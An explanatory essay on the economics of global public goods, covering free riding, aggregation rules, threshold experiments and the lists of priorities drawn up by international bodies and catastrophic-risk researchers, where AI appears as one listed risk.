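# Global public goods and catastrophic risk: why pandemics, climate, financial stability and AI are treated as problems for international institutions

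## What a global public good is and why states undersupply it

A global public good has benefits that reach most of the world, are not used up as people enjoy them, and are hard to withhold from anyone who did not contribute. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example. Every country has been free of the disease since the late 1970s, including those that gave nothing to the campaign against it, and one country's freedom from smallpox does not reduce another's. *Global Public Goods*, a survey of the economic literature by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), also lists curbing climate change, preserving world peace and limiting financial crises among the main examples.

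Economists expect states to supply too little of global public goods. A government weighs the cost of a contribution against the benefit to its own citizens, but most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. This reasoning underlies much of the case for giving international institutions responsibility for pandemics, climate change, financial crises and, more recently, the dangers of advanced AI.

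### Rivalry and exclusion

Public goods differ from the things people ordinarily buy because they are both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one country's use of it leaves as much for the others. It is non-excludable if there is no practical way to keep those who don't pay from benefiting. A good can have both properties, only one, or neither, which gives four types of good.

| | Suppliers can exclude non-payers | Suppliers cannot practicably exclude non-payers |
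|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a dose of vaccine | Common good: fish on the high seas |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: an encrypted satellite signal | Public good: a world free of smallpox |

Public goods tend to be underproduced, whereas fish on the high seas tend to be overharvested because any fish one fleet leaves may be caught by another. A supplier of a public good cannot charge non-payers if it cannot exclude them, so each beneficiary is tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the good while contributing little or nothing. Even where a supplier could exclude non-payers, doing so would be wasteful if the good is non-rival, since letting one more country benefit costs almost nothing. An encrypted satellite signal, for example, already reaches the receivers of people who have not subscribed, so letting them use it would add almost no cost.

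Law and technology can move a good from one category to another. A vaccine recipe is non-rival, and a patent makes it excludable, while publishing it without a patent makes it a public good. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues argue in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today* that in most cases people decide whether a good is public or private. Their view contributes to a continuing dispute over how broad the definition should be.

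Kaul and colleagues define a global public good as one whose benefits extend across countries and regions, across rich and poor groups, and even across generations. Street lighting, by contrast, serves a street, and an army serves a country. They apply the same test to the costs of "bads", such as violence. A spillover is a benefit or harm that one country's conduct brings to others.

### How much the world should supply

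The American economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should have. He needed very little space to do it: just two and a half pages, according to Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. The reasoning starts from a contrast with private goods. A loaf of bread feeds one household, so it is worth baking if some household values it at more than it costs. A unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the values add up. The world should therefore supply the good until the sum of all countries' marginal benefits equals marginal cost. A marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to a country, and marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce. For n countries,

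MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Samuelson modelled individuals in one economy and measured each person's benefit by how much private consumption they would give up for a little more of the public good. Applying his model to countries assumes that a government's valuation fairly represents its citizens' valuations, which is doubtful for some governments.

A government that decides alone provides the good only up to the point where its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost (MBᵢ = MC). Because it ignores the benefits to the other n − 1 countries, it provides less than would be best for all n countries together.

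### Ten countries

Suppose that ten equal countries can each supply one unit of some protection, such as a station that watches for new diseases, at a cost of 2.5. Each unit gives every country a benefit of 1. A unit is then worth 10 to the world and costs 2.5, so by Samuelson's condition the world should have all ten. (If the benefits shrank as stations accumulated, the right place to stop would be the station worth 0.25 to each country, because ten times 0.25 is 2.5.)

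A country that acts alone pays 2.5 for a benefit of 1 and loses 1.5. If all ten act, each receives 10, pays 2.5 and gains 7.5, so every government prefers ten stations to none. But each government does better by not acting, whatever the others do.

| Other countries that supply a unit | Net gain if this country supplies one too | Net gain if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
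| 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

In every row, a country that supplies the good is 1.5 worse off than if it had held back. So all ten hold back and each gets 0, when each would have had 7.5 if all had supplied it. This happens even if no country bears ill will or misreads the figures. Promises alone don't help much, because a country that breaks its promise while the other nine keep theirs gets 9 instead of 7.5.

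A smaller group can sometimes gain by going ahead without the rest, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* considers. In this example, three countries are enough. If three supply a unit each, each of them receives 3, pays 2.5 and gains 0.5, while the other seven receive 3 each and pay nothing. But the three have a free-rider problem among themselves. Any one of them would do better to drop out and receive 2 from the units the other two supply, unless its departure would make them stop as well.

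The result changes more if the countries differ in size. Suppose one country's benefit per unit is 4, perhaps because it has more people and trade to protect. It pays 2.5 and receives 4, a gain of 1.5 even if no other country contributes, so it acts. The American economist Mancur Olson called a group with at least one such member a privileged group. His book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) applied the theory of public goods to trade unions, lobbies and other organisations whose members share an interest.

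Privilege in this sense gets the good supplied, but too little of it. The other nine countries face the same figures as before, so they still don't build stations. The world ends up with one station and a net gain of 10.5 (total benefits of 13 less the cost of 2.5), when all ten stations would have brought a net gain of 105.

### Groups of states

Within a country, the usual remedy is compulsion. Olson had argued that a large group of self-interested people would not act for its common benefit without coercion or some special incentive. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives this as the reason states collect taxes and labour unions make membership compulsory. It then applies the theory to states themselves, treating an alliance as a producer of public goods whose "public" consists of governments.

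No world authority can tax a government or compel it to contribute. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and many treaties let their members withdraw. Even when an international body sets dues, it may not be able to collect them. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that many members of the United Nations, especially the smaller ones, had failed to meet their quotas. As a result, the American share had risen to a level that threatened the organisation's independence.

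States are better placed than taxpayers to supply a public good, because there are only about two hundred of them and a few are large enough to capture a sizeable part of any worldwide benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected the members of an international organisation to make real sacrifices for the common good, but still to provide too little of it and share the cost unevenly. Their example was two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same defence costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy more defence because it places a higher absolute value on it. In an alliance, each benefits from whatever the other buys. Big Atlantis still buys as much as it would have alone, which is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. The split is less extreme once the model allows for income, because free protection leaves Little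 Atlantis better off and it may spend part of that gain on its own forces.

The figures for NATO in 1964 loosely fit this pattern. The United States had about 60 per cent of the combined output of the fourteen members that Olson and Zeckhauser compared, and about 71 per cent of their defence spending. It spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, against 3.7 per cent for Belgium, 3.3 per cent for Denmark and 1.7 per cent for Luxembourg. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence is about 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal, which was then fighting colonial wars in Africa, had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share; without it the correlation rises to about 0.73. Some American defence spending also served American purposes outside the alliance, so free riding cannot explain the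 whole difference.

Looking back on the paper, Zeckhauser found the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC. A high oil price is a public good for the cartel's members, though it harms nearly everyone else. When OPEC had to cut production to keep the price up, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts.

### A leading power

If the largest country carries most of the burden anyway, perhaps a sufficiently dominant one could carry enough of it. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at MIT, drew this conclusion from the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump was so deep and so long because no country would take responsibility for stabilising the world economy. In his account, that meant keeping a market open for goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, making long-term loans abroad when business was slack, and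 lending to the financial system in a panic. Britain had done this up to 1913. By 1929, he wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't" (quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong, *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*).

Political scientists turned the argument into the theory of hegemonic stability, a hegemon being a state with preponderant power over others. Kindleberger (1986), in *International Public Good without International Government*, described the wider problem in terms of public goods. His leading power is in effect the large member of Olson's privileged group, and the interwar years show a weakness in relying on such a member. The United States had the means to stabilise the world economy and suffered badly when nobody did, but on Eichengreen and DeLong's reading, it did not yet realise that stability required it to lead. A government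 may fail to notice that a contribution worth 4 to its country would cost only 2.5.

Kindleberger did not think a leading power was the best arrangement either. He expected America's willingness to bear the burden to falter. Of the arrangements that might follow, he found states ceding economic sovereignty to international institutions the most attractive, but perhaps the least likely because it was difficult.

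The phrase "global public goods" reached a wider policy audience in 1999, when Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern published a collection of essays under that title. In the 2003 sequel, Kaul and colleagues say the first book was meant to make the concept a common policymaking tool. They want the group that decides about a good to match the group it affects, a proposal that has little to do with hegemons. They also object that financing for such goods is often treated as foreign aid, which distorts the goods' value.

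The leading power has become less dependable. In *Davos 2026*, a speech given that January, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) credited American hegemony with helping to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security, and declared that "this bargain no longer works". Although Carney was making the case for Canada's own foreign policy, the complaint fits the four-way table. Carney said that great powers have begun to use financial infrastructure for coercion. A payment system from which its owner can expel a country is a club good, even if it seemed public before the owner expelled anyone. Carney proposed that middle powers form coalitions issue by issue, arguing that investing together in resilience costs less than building separate fortresses. Such coalitions resemble the group of three in the ten-country example, and their members face the same temptation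 to let the others pay.

### Rare disasters and the right level of government

The theory so far applies to weather forecasts as well as to the survival of civilisation. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or worldwide economic or social collapse, up to human extinction. Not every measure against such a risk needs a world body. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it well. A town can run its own fire brigade, and the countries along a river can manage its floods together. Buchholz and Sandler argue that regional public goods like flood management raise a question of subsidiarity and involve different actors from global ones. Under this principle, anyone who wants to move a task to a higher level has to show that the lower level would do it badly.

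Undersupply is easier to show for a rare worldwide disaster, chiefly because most of the victims live outside the state that pays for prevention. In an invented example, a programme costs $10 billion a year and lowers, by one in ten thousand, the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people, spread evenly over the world's population. On average it saves 10,000 lives a year, at $1 million each. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the American share, would save 400 of its own citizens a year, at $25 million each. For a country with 1 per cent, the figure is $100 million. If governments will pay up to $10 million to prevent the death of one of their citizens, the programme is well worth its cost to the world as a whole, but too expensive for any country with less than a tenth of the world's population to fund alone, which means every country except India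 and China.

A larger disaster can also give a large state more reason to act alone. If the death toll were ten times higher, the country with 4 per cent of the world's people would save 4,000 of its own citizens a year at $2.5 million each, and should then pay for the whole programme without waiting for others. A worse catastrophe therefore makes it more likely that some large state makes the group a privileged one. This holds at least where one state's money can buy the protection, which depends on how national efforts combine. Fear can have a similar effect. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, allies might no longer reduce their own effort when others helped. They pointed out that the British war effort did not slacken between 1941 and 1944 while American strength was growing.

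Wartime Britain could see the danger it faced, but a government asked to spend money guarding against a disaster that has never happened has to act on an estimate. Its voters will not be able to tell afterwards whether the money did anything, because an underfunded programme and a well-funded one look the same in any year without the disaster.

Governments have mostly learned how to prevent accidents from ones that have already happened. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. States can learn to cooperate in the same way, by contributing more to a common protection after a shortfall in it does visible harm. A disaster that strikes once in several generations offers few such lessons, and millions of people may die before survivors learn from it. Human extinction would leave no survivors to learn, and it would also take away the lives of everyone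 who might have come later. Kaul and colleagues count later generations among the beneficiaries of a global public good, but those generations have no government that could offer to pay a share.

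## How national efforts combine: sums, weakest links, best shots and thresholds

In the ten-country example, each station for detecting new diseases gave the world the same extra protection, whichever country built it. Many global public goods work differently. If a virus survives in one country, it can spread again to all the others, so one government's failure can undo everyone else's work. With a vaccine recipe, one laboratory's success is enough, even if all the others fail.

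An aggregation rule, which economists also call an "aggregation technology", is the way separate contributions combine into the total amount of a good. The rule determines whose contribution matters most, and so what an international institution could usefully do.

### Four formulas

Economists traditionally assumed that public goods were summation goods, whose level is the sum of all contributions, as with cuts in greenhouse gases. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed two other possibilities. The level of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution. Dykes against flooding are the classic example, because the sea comes in over the lowest one. The level of a best-shot good equals the largest single contribution. If several countries try to divert a comet, only the best attempt counts. Sandler (2023), a presentation to the United Nations also titled *Global Public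 Goods*, adds threshold goods, which exist only once contributions reach a minimum total. One of its examples is an early-warning system for tsunamis, which is of little use until it has enough sensors.

Suppose a large, a medium-sized and a small country contribute 10, 6 and 2 units, and the threshold, for goods that have one, is 15. In the formulas below, q₁ to qₙ are the contributions of n countries and T is the threshold.

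| Rule | Amount of the good | With contributions of 10, 6 and 2 | Whose extra unit adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ | 18 | Any country's |
| Weakest link | min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) | 2 | Only the small country's |
| Best shot | max(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) | 10 | Only the large country's |
| Threshold | All of it if q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≥ T, otherwise none | All of it, because 18 is more than 15 | Nobody's |

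Under the weakest-link rule, 8 of the large country's units and 4 of the middle-sized country's add nothing to the outcome. Under the best-shot rule, the middle-sized and small countries could have contributed nothing without changing the outcome.

With a threshold of 15, the countries' contributions exceed it by 3, so an extra unit adds nothing. If the small country withdraws, the total falls to 16 and the good is still provided. The total falls to 12 without the middle-sized country and to 8 without the large one, so the good is lost if either one withdraws. If the total had been 14, one more unit from any of the three would have provided the whole good.

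Real goods seldom fit a formula exactly. Sandler allows for weighted sums, a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + … + aₙqₙ, in which a unit from one country counts for more than a unit from another. In controlling an Ebola outbreak, for example, effort close to the outbreak presumably does the most good. Sandler also lists "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the smallest or largest contribution matters most but the others still count.

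### What an institution has to do

Under summation, one country's unit is a perfect substitute for another's, so countries are tempted to free ride. If the large country adds a unit, the other two can cut back and still enjoy as much of the good as before. Sandler points out that even a group of willing countries can fail, because outsiders respond to the group's extra effort by doing less. An institution for a summation good therefore has to measure each country's contribution and penalize those that contribute too little.

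Moving money from one contributor to another does not increase the total amount of the good. Suppose the large country gives the small one $1 billion. If the large country then spends $1 billion less on the good and the small country spends $1 billion more, the total is unchanged and each has as much left for everything else as before, so neither has a reason to respond differently. Economists call this the neutrality result. It applies only among countries that contribute both before and after the transfer and can produce the good at the same cost. If one can produce it more cheaply, a transfer to that country increases the total.

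Free riding largely disappears under the weakest-link rule, because no country can make up for what another fails to contribute. With ten equal countries again, and each extra unit of the good worth 1 to every country, raising the level by one takes a unit from all ten. If a unit costs 0.8, the world pays 8 and gains 10, while each country pays 0.8 and gains 1. Each country's interest therefore matches the world's, provided that the others contribute too. At the earlier cost of 2.5, the world would pay 25 to gain 10, and every country would be right to refuse. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on players who took turns to contribute. As predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best-shot.

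Equal countries can still provide too little of a weakest-link good. A government that expects the others to do little will do little itself, so all ten may stay at a low level even though each would willingly match a higher one. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) let players in a weakest-link game form an institution. Players did so, and contributions rose, but not to the level that would have been best for everyone.

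If countries are unequal, the poorest may be unable to match the others. The large country in the example gains nothing from an eleventh unit at home, but it would gain from paying for a third unit in the small country. An institution for a weakest-link good should therefore build up the capacity of the countries furthest behind. Free riding then returns, because every rich country would prefer another to pay for the help.

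A best-shot good needs only one supplier, so inequality can be an advantage. If one country is rich enough to gain from acting alone, the group is privileged in Olson's sense. If several countries could act, each may wait for the others, or they may all do the same work. If no country could afford the job alone, they can pool their money. In the example, a joint project with all three budgets would reach 18, while the large country alone would reach 10. An institution can divide the cost and decide who does the work. If the good is a patented discovery, an institution can also secure access for countries that could not have produced it themselves.

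Contributions to a threshold good may be wasted. The middle-sized country gets no benefit from its 6 units unless the large country contributes too, and the large country is in the same position. Each would contribute if it were sure the other would. An institution can provide that assurance, for instance through a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. The small country still has a reason to free ride, because its 2 units don't affect the outcome.

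### Barrett's five types

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett uses a similar classification, sorting global public goods into five types by what governments have to agree on. The table below condenses a longer table by Barrett, which *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces and then applies to AI.

| Type | Supply depends on | Examples | Need to share costs? | Hard to enforce? |
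|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or one group | Asteroid defence, geoengineering | Yes, if countries supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
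| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time and for oil tankers | No | No, once enough countries take part |

Barrett calls summation "aggregate effort". Even a best-shot good may need an agreement. For example, one country might be able to cool the planet by itself through geoengineering, which means deliberate large-scale interference with the climate, but others may not want it to, or may want a different temperature.

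Mutual restraint has no formula of its own for combining national efforts. It costs governments little money, but they give up an advantage. Wulfsohn recounts Barrett's example of the nuclear taboo. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting a country that had none. This kind of restraint resembles a weakest-link good because one breach could end the taboo for everybody. Aid can help a government that fails to vaccinate its children because it lacks money or clinics, but a government that builds a bomb does not lack capacity, so Barrett looks to treaties, norms and customary law instead.

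Nearly everyone must also want restraint for it to be a public good. Barrett extends the idea of restraint as a public good to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, objects that it is unclear how many people worldwide have an informed opinion, or any opinion, about medical uses of cloning. Anomaly wants to distinguish what people collectively desire from what some moral theory holds to be desirable. The objection is sound and applies to any proposal to ban a technology that some countries expect to benefit from.

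### Is climate change a sum or a weakest link?

Specialists sometimes classify the same good differently. Barrett lists peacekeeping as a single best effort, while Sandler lists the deployment of peacekeeping forces under summation. Both can be right, because one capable army may be enough to stop a small war, but a dozen missions at once need troops from many countries.

Two reports disagree about how to classify climate change mitigation. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods, in *Meeting Global Challenges* (2006), described it as a "summation" problem and disease eradication as a "weakest link" one. *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026), a policy brief from Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers, classes both as weakest-link goods on the ground that they require significant effort by all parties.

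The Task Force has the stronger argument, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Under the weakest-link formula, the world's progress would be no greater than that of the country that did least, so a single country that cut nothing would cancel every other country's cuts. Anomaly gives the examples of Monaco and Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter much either way. If the small country in the example refused to cut its emissions, the world would still have 16 units of cuts instead of 18, whereas if it refused to vaccinate against polio, the world might never be rid of the disease.

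Club de Madrid's view is closer to correct for the biggest emitters if the climate has a dangerous threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers a case in which warming above, say, 2°C brings catastrophe, and the world cannot stay below that limit without cuts by large emitters such as China and the United States. Each of them then has a veto, as the large and middle-sized countries do when the threshold is 15. If the threshold rises to 18, the small country has one too. A climate target would therefore behave like a weakest-link good if meeting it took every cut that every country could make, but small emitters are dispensable under any less demanding target.

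Whether cutting emissions is classed as a weakest-link or a summation problem affects where money and diplomatic effort go. A government that sees it as a weakest-link problem would concentrate on the countries that do least, many of which are poor and emit very little. If it sees a summation problem, it would look for the places where a given amount of money prevents the most emissions.

### Experiments with a threshold

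A dangerous threshold could make cooperation easier, because a country has a selfish reason to cut emissions if its cuts would prevent a catastrophe. Researchers have tested this idea with games played for money.

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they faced a stated 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

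A player who paid an equal share of the target, €20, was sure to keep €20 if the group reached it. If nobody paid anything, a player could expect to keep €4 at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent, so reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Groups did succeed more often when the risk was higher, but only half reached the target even at 90 per cent, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

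Those players could not make promises to one another. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later version of the game in which, for the first three rounds, the software made three members of each group pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. When the players could then choose how much to pay, the three who had paid nothing still gave much less than the rest. In some groups, players could announce non-binding pledges. The richer players used these to offer compensation, the poorer ones trusted them, and far more of these groups avoided the loss.

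Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when nobody knows where the threshold lies. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then chose, once, how many chips to buy.

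An equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If all ten players buy 15, each ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 ends up with only €22.75, because the group's 135 chips fall short of the threshold and it suffers the loss. Players who trust one another to buy their share therefore have no reason to cheat. But if nobody buys any chips, each ends up with €16, and no single player can buy enough to change that. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

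In some groups, a spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player on top of the €0.05 that the chip pays anyway. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. The players face the same free-rider problem as the ten countries, in the form that game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma.

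| Threshold | Loss per player | Average number of chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. Players who didn't know the threshold pledged about one chip more, on average, than those who did, but then bought about half as many. When the threshold was known, nearly everyone bought at least as much as they had pledged. Only two of those groups failed, each because one member bought far less than they had pledged.

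Barrett and Dannenberg later narrowed the range of possible thresholds to see how precisely groups needed to know the threshold to succeed. Hurlstone and colleagues report that every group still failed when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but four in ten succeeded when it was 145 to 155. Climate scientists are unlikely to achieve that precision soon.

A tipping point might become detectable as it approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a warning would increase cooperation among 240 people, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. At first, players with an uncertain threshold knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent catastrophe.

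The evidence is mixed. *All It Takes Is One* (2021), which compares the summation and weakest-link rules in the laboratory, found that an uncertain threshold did not affect contributions under summation. It did the most harm under the weakest-link rule, where the rest of the group cannot compensate for one low contribution. The collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg observed may therefore be partly due to details of their game, such as the tenfold jump in the price of a chip. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, which suggests that warnings about dangerous climate change have helped somewhat.

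### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg thought their results resembled the climate talks. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts that were too small to meet it. Players who faced an uncertain threshold likewise proposed an ambitious target, pledged less than it required and contributed less than they had pledged. But ordinary free riding on a summation good could have produced the same diplomatic record without any threshold, so the resemblance is weak evidence that uncertainty was to blame.

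The experiments are better evidence about incentives. Researchers can change one feature of a game, keep the others fixed, and see what that feature does. Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students that the game had anything to do with climate, so opinions about climate policy cannot explain the results. The same logic could apply to a fish stock that collapses below some unknown size, or to a disease that becomes resistant to treatment once antibiotic use passes an unknown limit.

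The success rates do not carry over to states. A student stands to lose €15 within the hour, while a minister spends taxpayers' money, needs their votes and will have left office before the damage arrives. Governments also deal with each other for decades. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore criticise single-round games, in which players can judge one another only by their pledges and not by their past conduct. A long record could give governments good reason to trust or distrust each other.

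States also differ far more than the players in most of these games. Waichman (2019) varied the players' wealth and the size of their potential losses. Groups whose members stood to lose different amounts prevented catastrophe more often than groups of equals, while unequal wealth made no significant difference. Perhaps the players with the most to lose took the lead, as the large member of a privileged group does. Games between identical players may therefore not always overstate how easily real countries would cooperate.

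Governments can also change the rules, which no player could. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that science could ever remove most of the uncertainty about climate thresholds. They advised negotiators to stop relying on fear of catastrophe alone and to give countries other reasons to join an agreement, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out.

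## The lists of priority global public goods and how items get onto them

Treaties and trade restrictions take years to negotiate, so governments cannot use them for every good whose benefits cross a border. Since the late 1990s, international organisations and expert groups have published lists of the global public goods they think should come first. The best known is the 2006 list from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, chaired by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, and Tidjane Thiam, a former minister in Côte d'Ivoire. It has six priorities: infectious disease, climate change, financial stability, international trade, peace and security, and knowledge.

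To qualify, an issue had to matter to the whole international community, be one that countries mostly could not or would not deal with alone, and have been defined as a common concern by a broad international consensus or some other legitimate process. Only the second condition resembles the economic theory of public goods, and the other two depend on what governments can agree about.

### How the Task Force chose

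Governments had already disagreed over the phrase "global public goods" at two summits in 2002, which Carbone (2007) describes in *Supporting or Resisting Global Public Goods?*. France and Sweden wanted the summits to take up the idea, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) had promoted since publishing Kaul, Grunberg and Stern's book in 1999. The United States questioned its economic basis, Japan found it unclear, and both opposed the global taxes that some supporters proposed. The G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, supported the idea at first but later opposed it, because it feared the money would come out of existing aid and because nobody could say who would choose the goods. Delegates at the summit on development finance in Monterrey left the phrase out of the final text. In Johannesburg later that year, delegates agreed only to hold workshops on "issues of global public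 interest".

France and Sweden then set up the Task Force in April 2003, outside the formal negotiations. By its second meeting, in March 2004, it had provisionally agreed on a definition and six priorities. It held regional consultations in Addis Ababa, Brussels, Manila and Santiago in early 2005. The final list was nearly the same, except that "natural commons" had narrowed to climate change. Most members came from developing or newly industrialised countries, which counts in the Task Force's favour. But its own test required a broad consensus, and it consulted the regions after it had provisionally chosen the goods.

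One member, Inge Kaul, the economist who had done most to popularise the concept, refused to endorse the result. The published report names her but gives no reason. Kaul explained her refusal in a 2015 interview, the basis of the Devpolicy Talks podcast episode *Global public goods and the architecture of cooperation*. She recalled that the other members insisted global public goods are good for everybody. Kaul thought this would let powerful states tell weaker ones what was good for them. In her view, a good is public because it affects everyone, whether they want it or not. She said she did not care whether other people smoked unless the fumes filled a room she was in. Countries also rank goods differently. Kaul expected Ethiopian women who risk dying in childbirth to put affordable medicines ahead of a stable climate, though they may well want that too.

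The Task Force was more careful in its report than Kaul remembered when she spoke nine years later. It conceded that countries often disagree about whether a "good" is good, and that some may profit from a warmer climate for a time. Kaul also remembered ten priorities instead of six, perhaps because an earlier UN report on the Millennium Declaration had listed ten. Her worry still has some basis, because the Task Force gave the richer, more populous and historically influential countries a special responsibility to move first, and those countries are likely to begin with the goods they want themselves.

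### Later lists

The United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, uses a looser test, counting as global public goods those issues that benefit humanity as a whole and that no single state or actor can manage alone. Guterres described peace as one of the main global public goods the UN exists to deliver, and wrote that a sustainable and equitable world economy has the characteristics of one. He also said he would ask an advisory board led by former heads of state and government to identify more.

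The World Bank's list changed considerably between 2001 and 2023. In 2001, according to Carbone, the Bank proposed communicable disease, trade, financial stability, knowledge and the global commons, which is close to the Task Force's six without peace and security. In 2023, when the Bank rewrote its mission as ending poverty "on a livable planet", it named eight global challenges. It kept pandemics, climate change and biodiversity from the older list, dropped trade, finance and knowledge, and added water, food, energy access, digitalisation, and fragility and conflict. This may be partly because the Bank lends mostly to governments for work inside their own countries, and can lend more easily for a water system than for trade rules.

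Other lists also match the interests of the people who wrote them. *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (Ress, 2013) collects more than twenty definitions, including one from the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who asked in 2002 which global public goods would serve the United States. Nye listed six, with no separate heading for disease: regional balances of power, open markets, open access to the seas and other commons, international laws and institutions, development, and mediation in conflicts.

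UN members adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. Club de Madrid reads the pact as implicitly endorsing a broad definition of global public goods, because it treats problems as different as biodiversity loss, financial instability and digital governance as matters for collective action. Club de Madrid's June 2026 brief uses three cases: water security, public health, and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as those for digital identity and payments.

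### Lists drawn up by severity of harm

Researchers who study catastrophic risk start from the damage a disaster could do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. His estimates were 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. These are his own judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

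In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an official assessment of catastrophic risks. RAND, a research institute, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024. It covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

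| List | Test for an entry | Entries | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP, 1999 | Benefits or costs reach most countries, groups and generations | Twelve, including the ozone layer, knowledge, peace and freedom from poverty | None |
| International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006 | Important to all, beyond countries acting alone, and widely agreed | Disease, climate, finance, trade, peace and security, knowledge | None |
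| United Nations, *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Benefits humanity as a whole; no single actor can manage it | Peace and a fair world economy, among others | A possible subject for a digital compact |
| World Bank, 2023 | Cross-border problems that bear on poverty | Climate, pandemics, biodiversity, water, food, energy, digitalisation, conflict | No entry of its own |
| Pact for the Future, 2024 | UN members agree that it needs collective action | Climate, pandemics, biodiversity, finance and digital governance, among others | One of five objectives in the digital annex |
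| Club de Madrid, 2026 | Benefits cross borders; markets and single states supply too little | Cases: water, public health, digital infrastructure | A passing mention |
| Ord, 2020 | Chance of destroying humanity's potential within a century | AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate, natural hazards | The largest single risk |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Risk to society on the largest scale | AI, pandemics, nuclear war | The subject of the statement |
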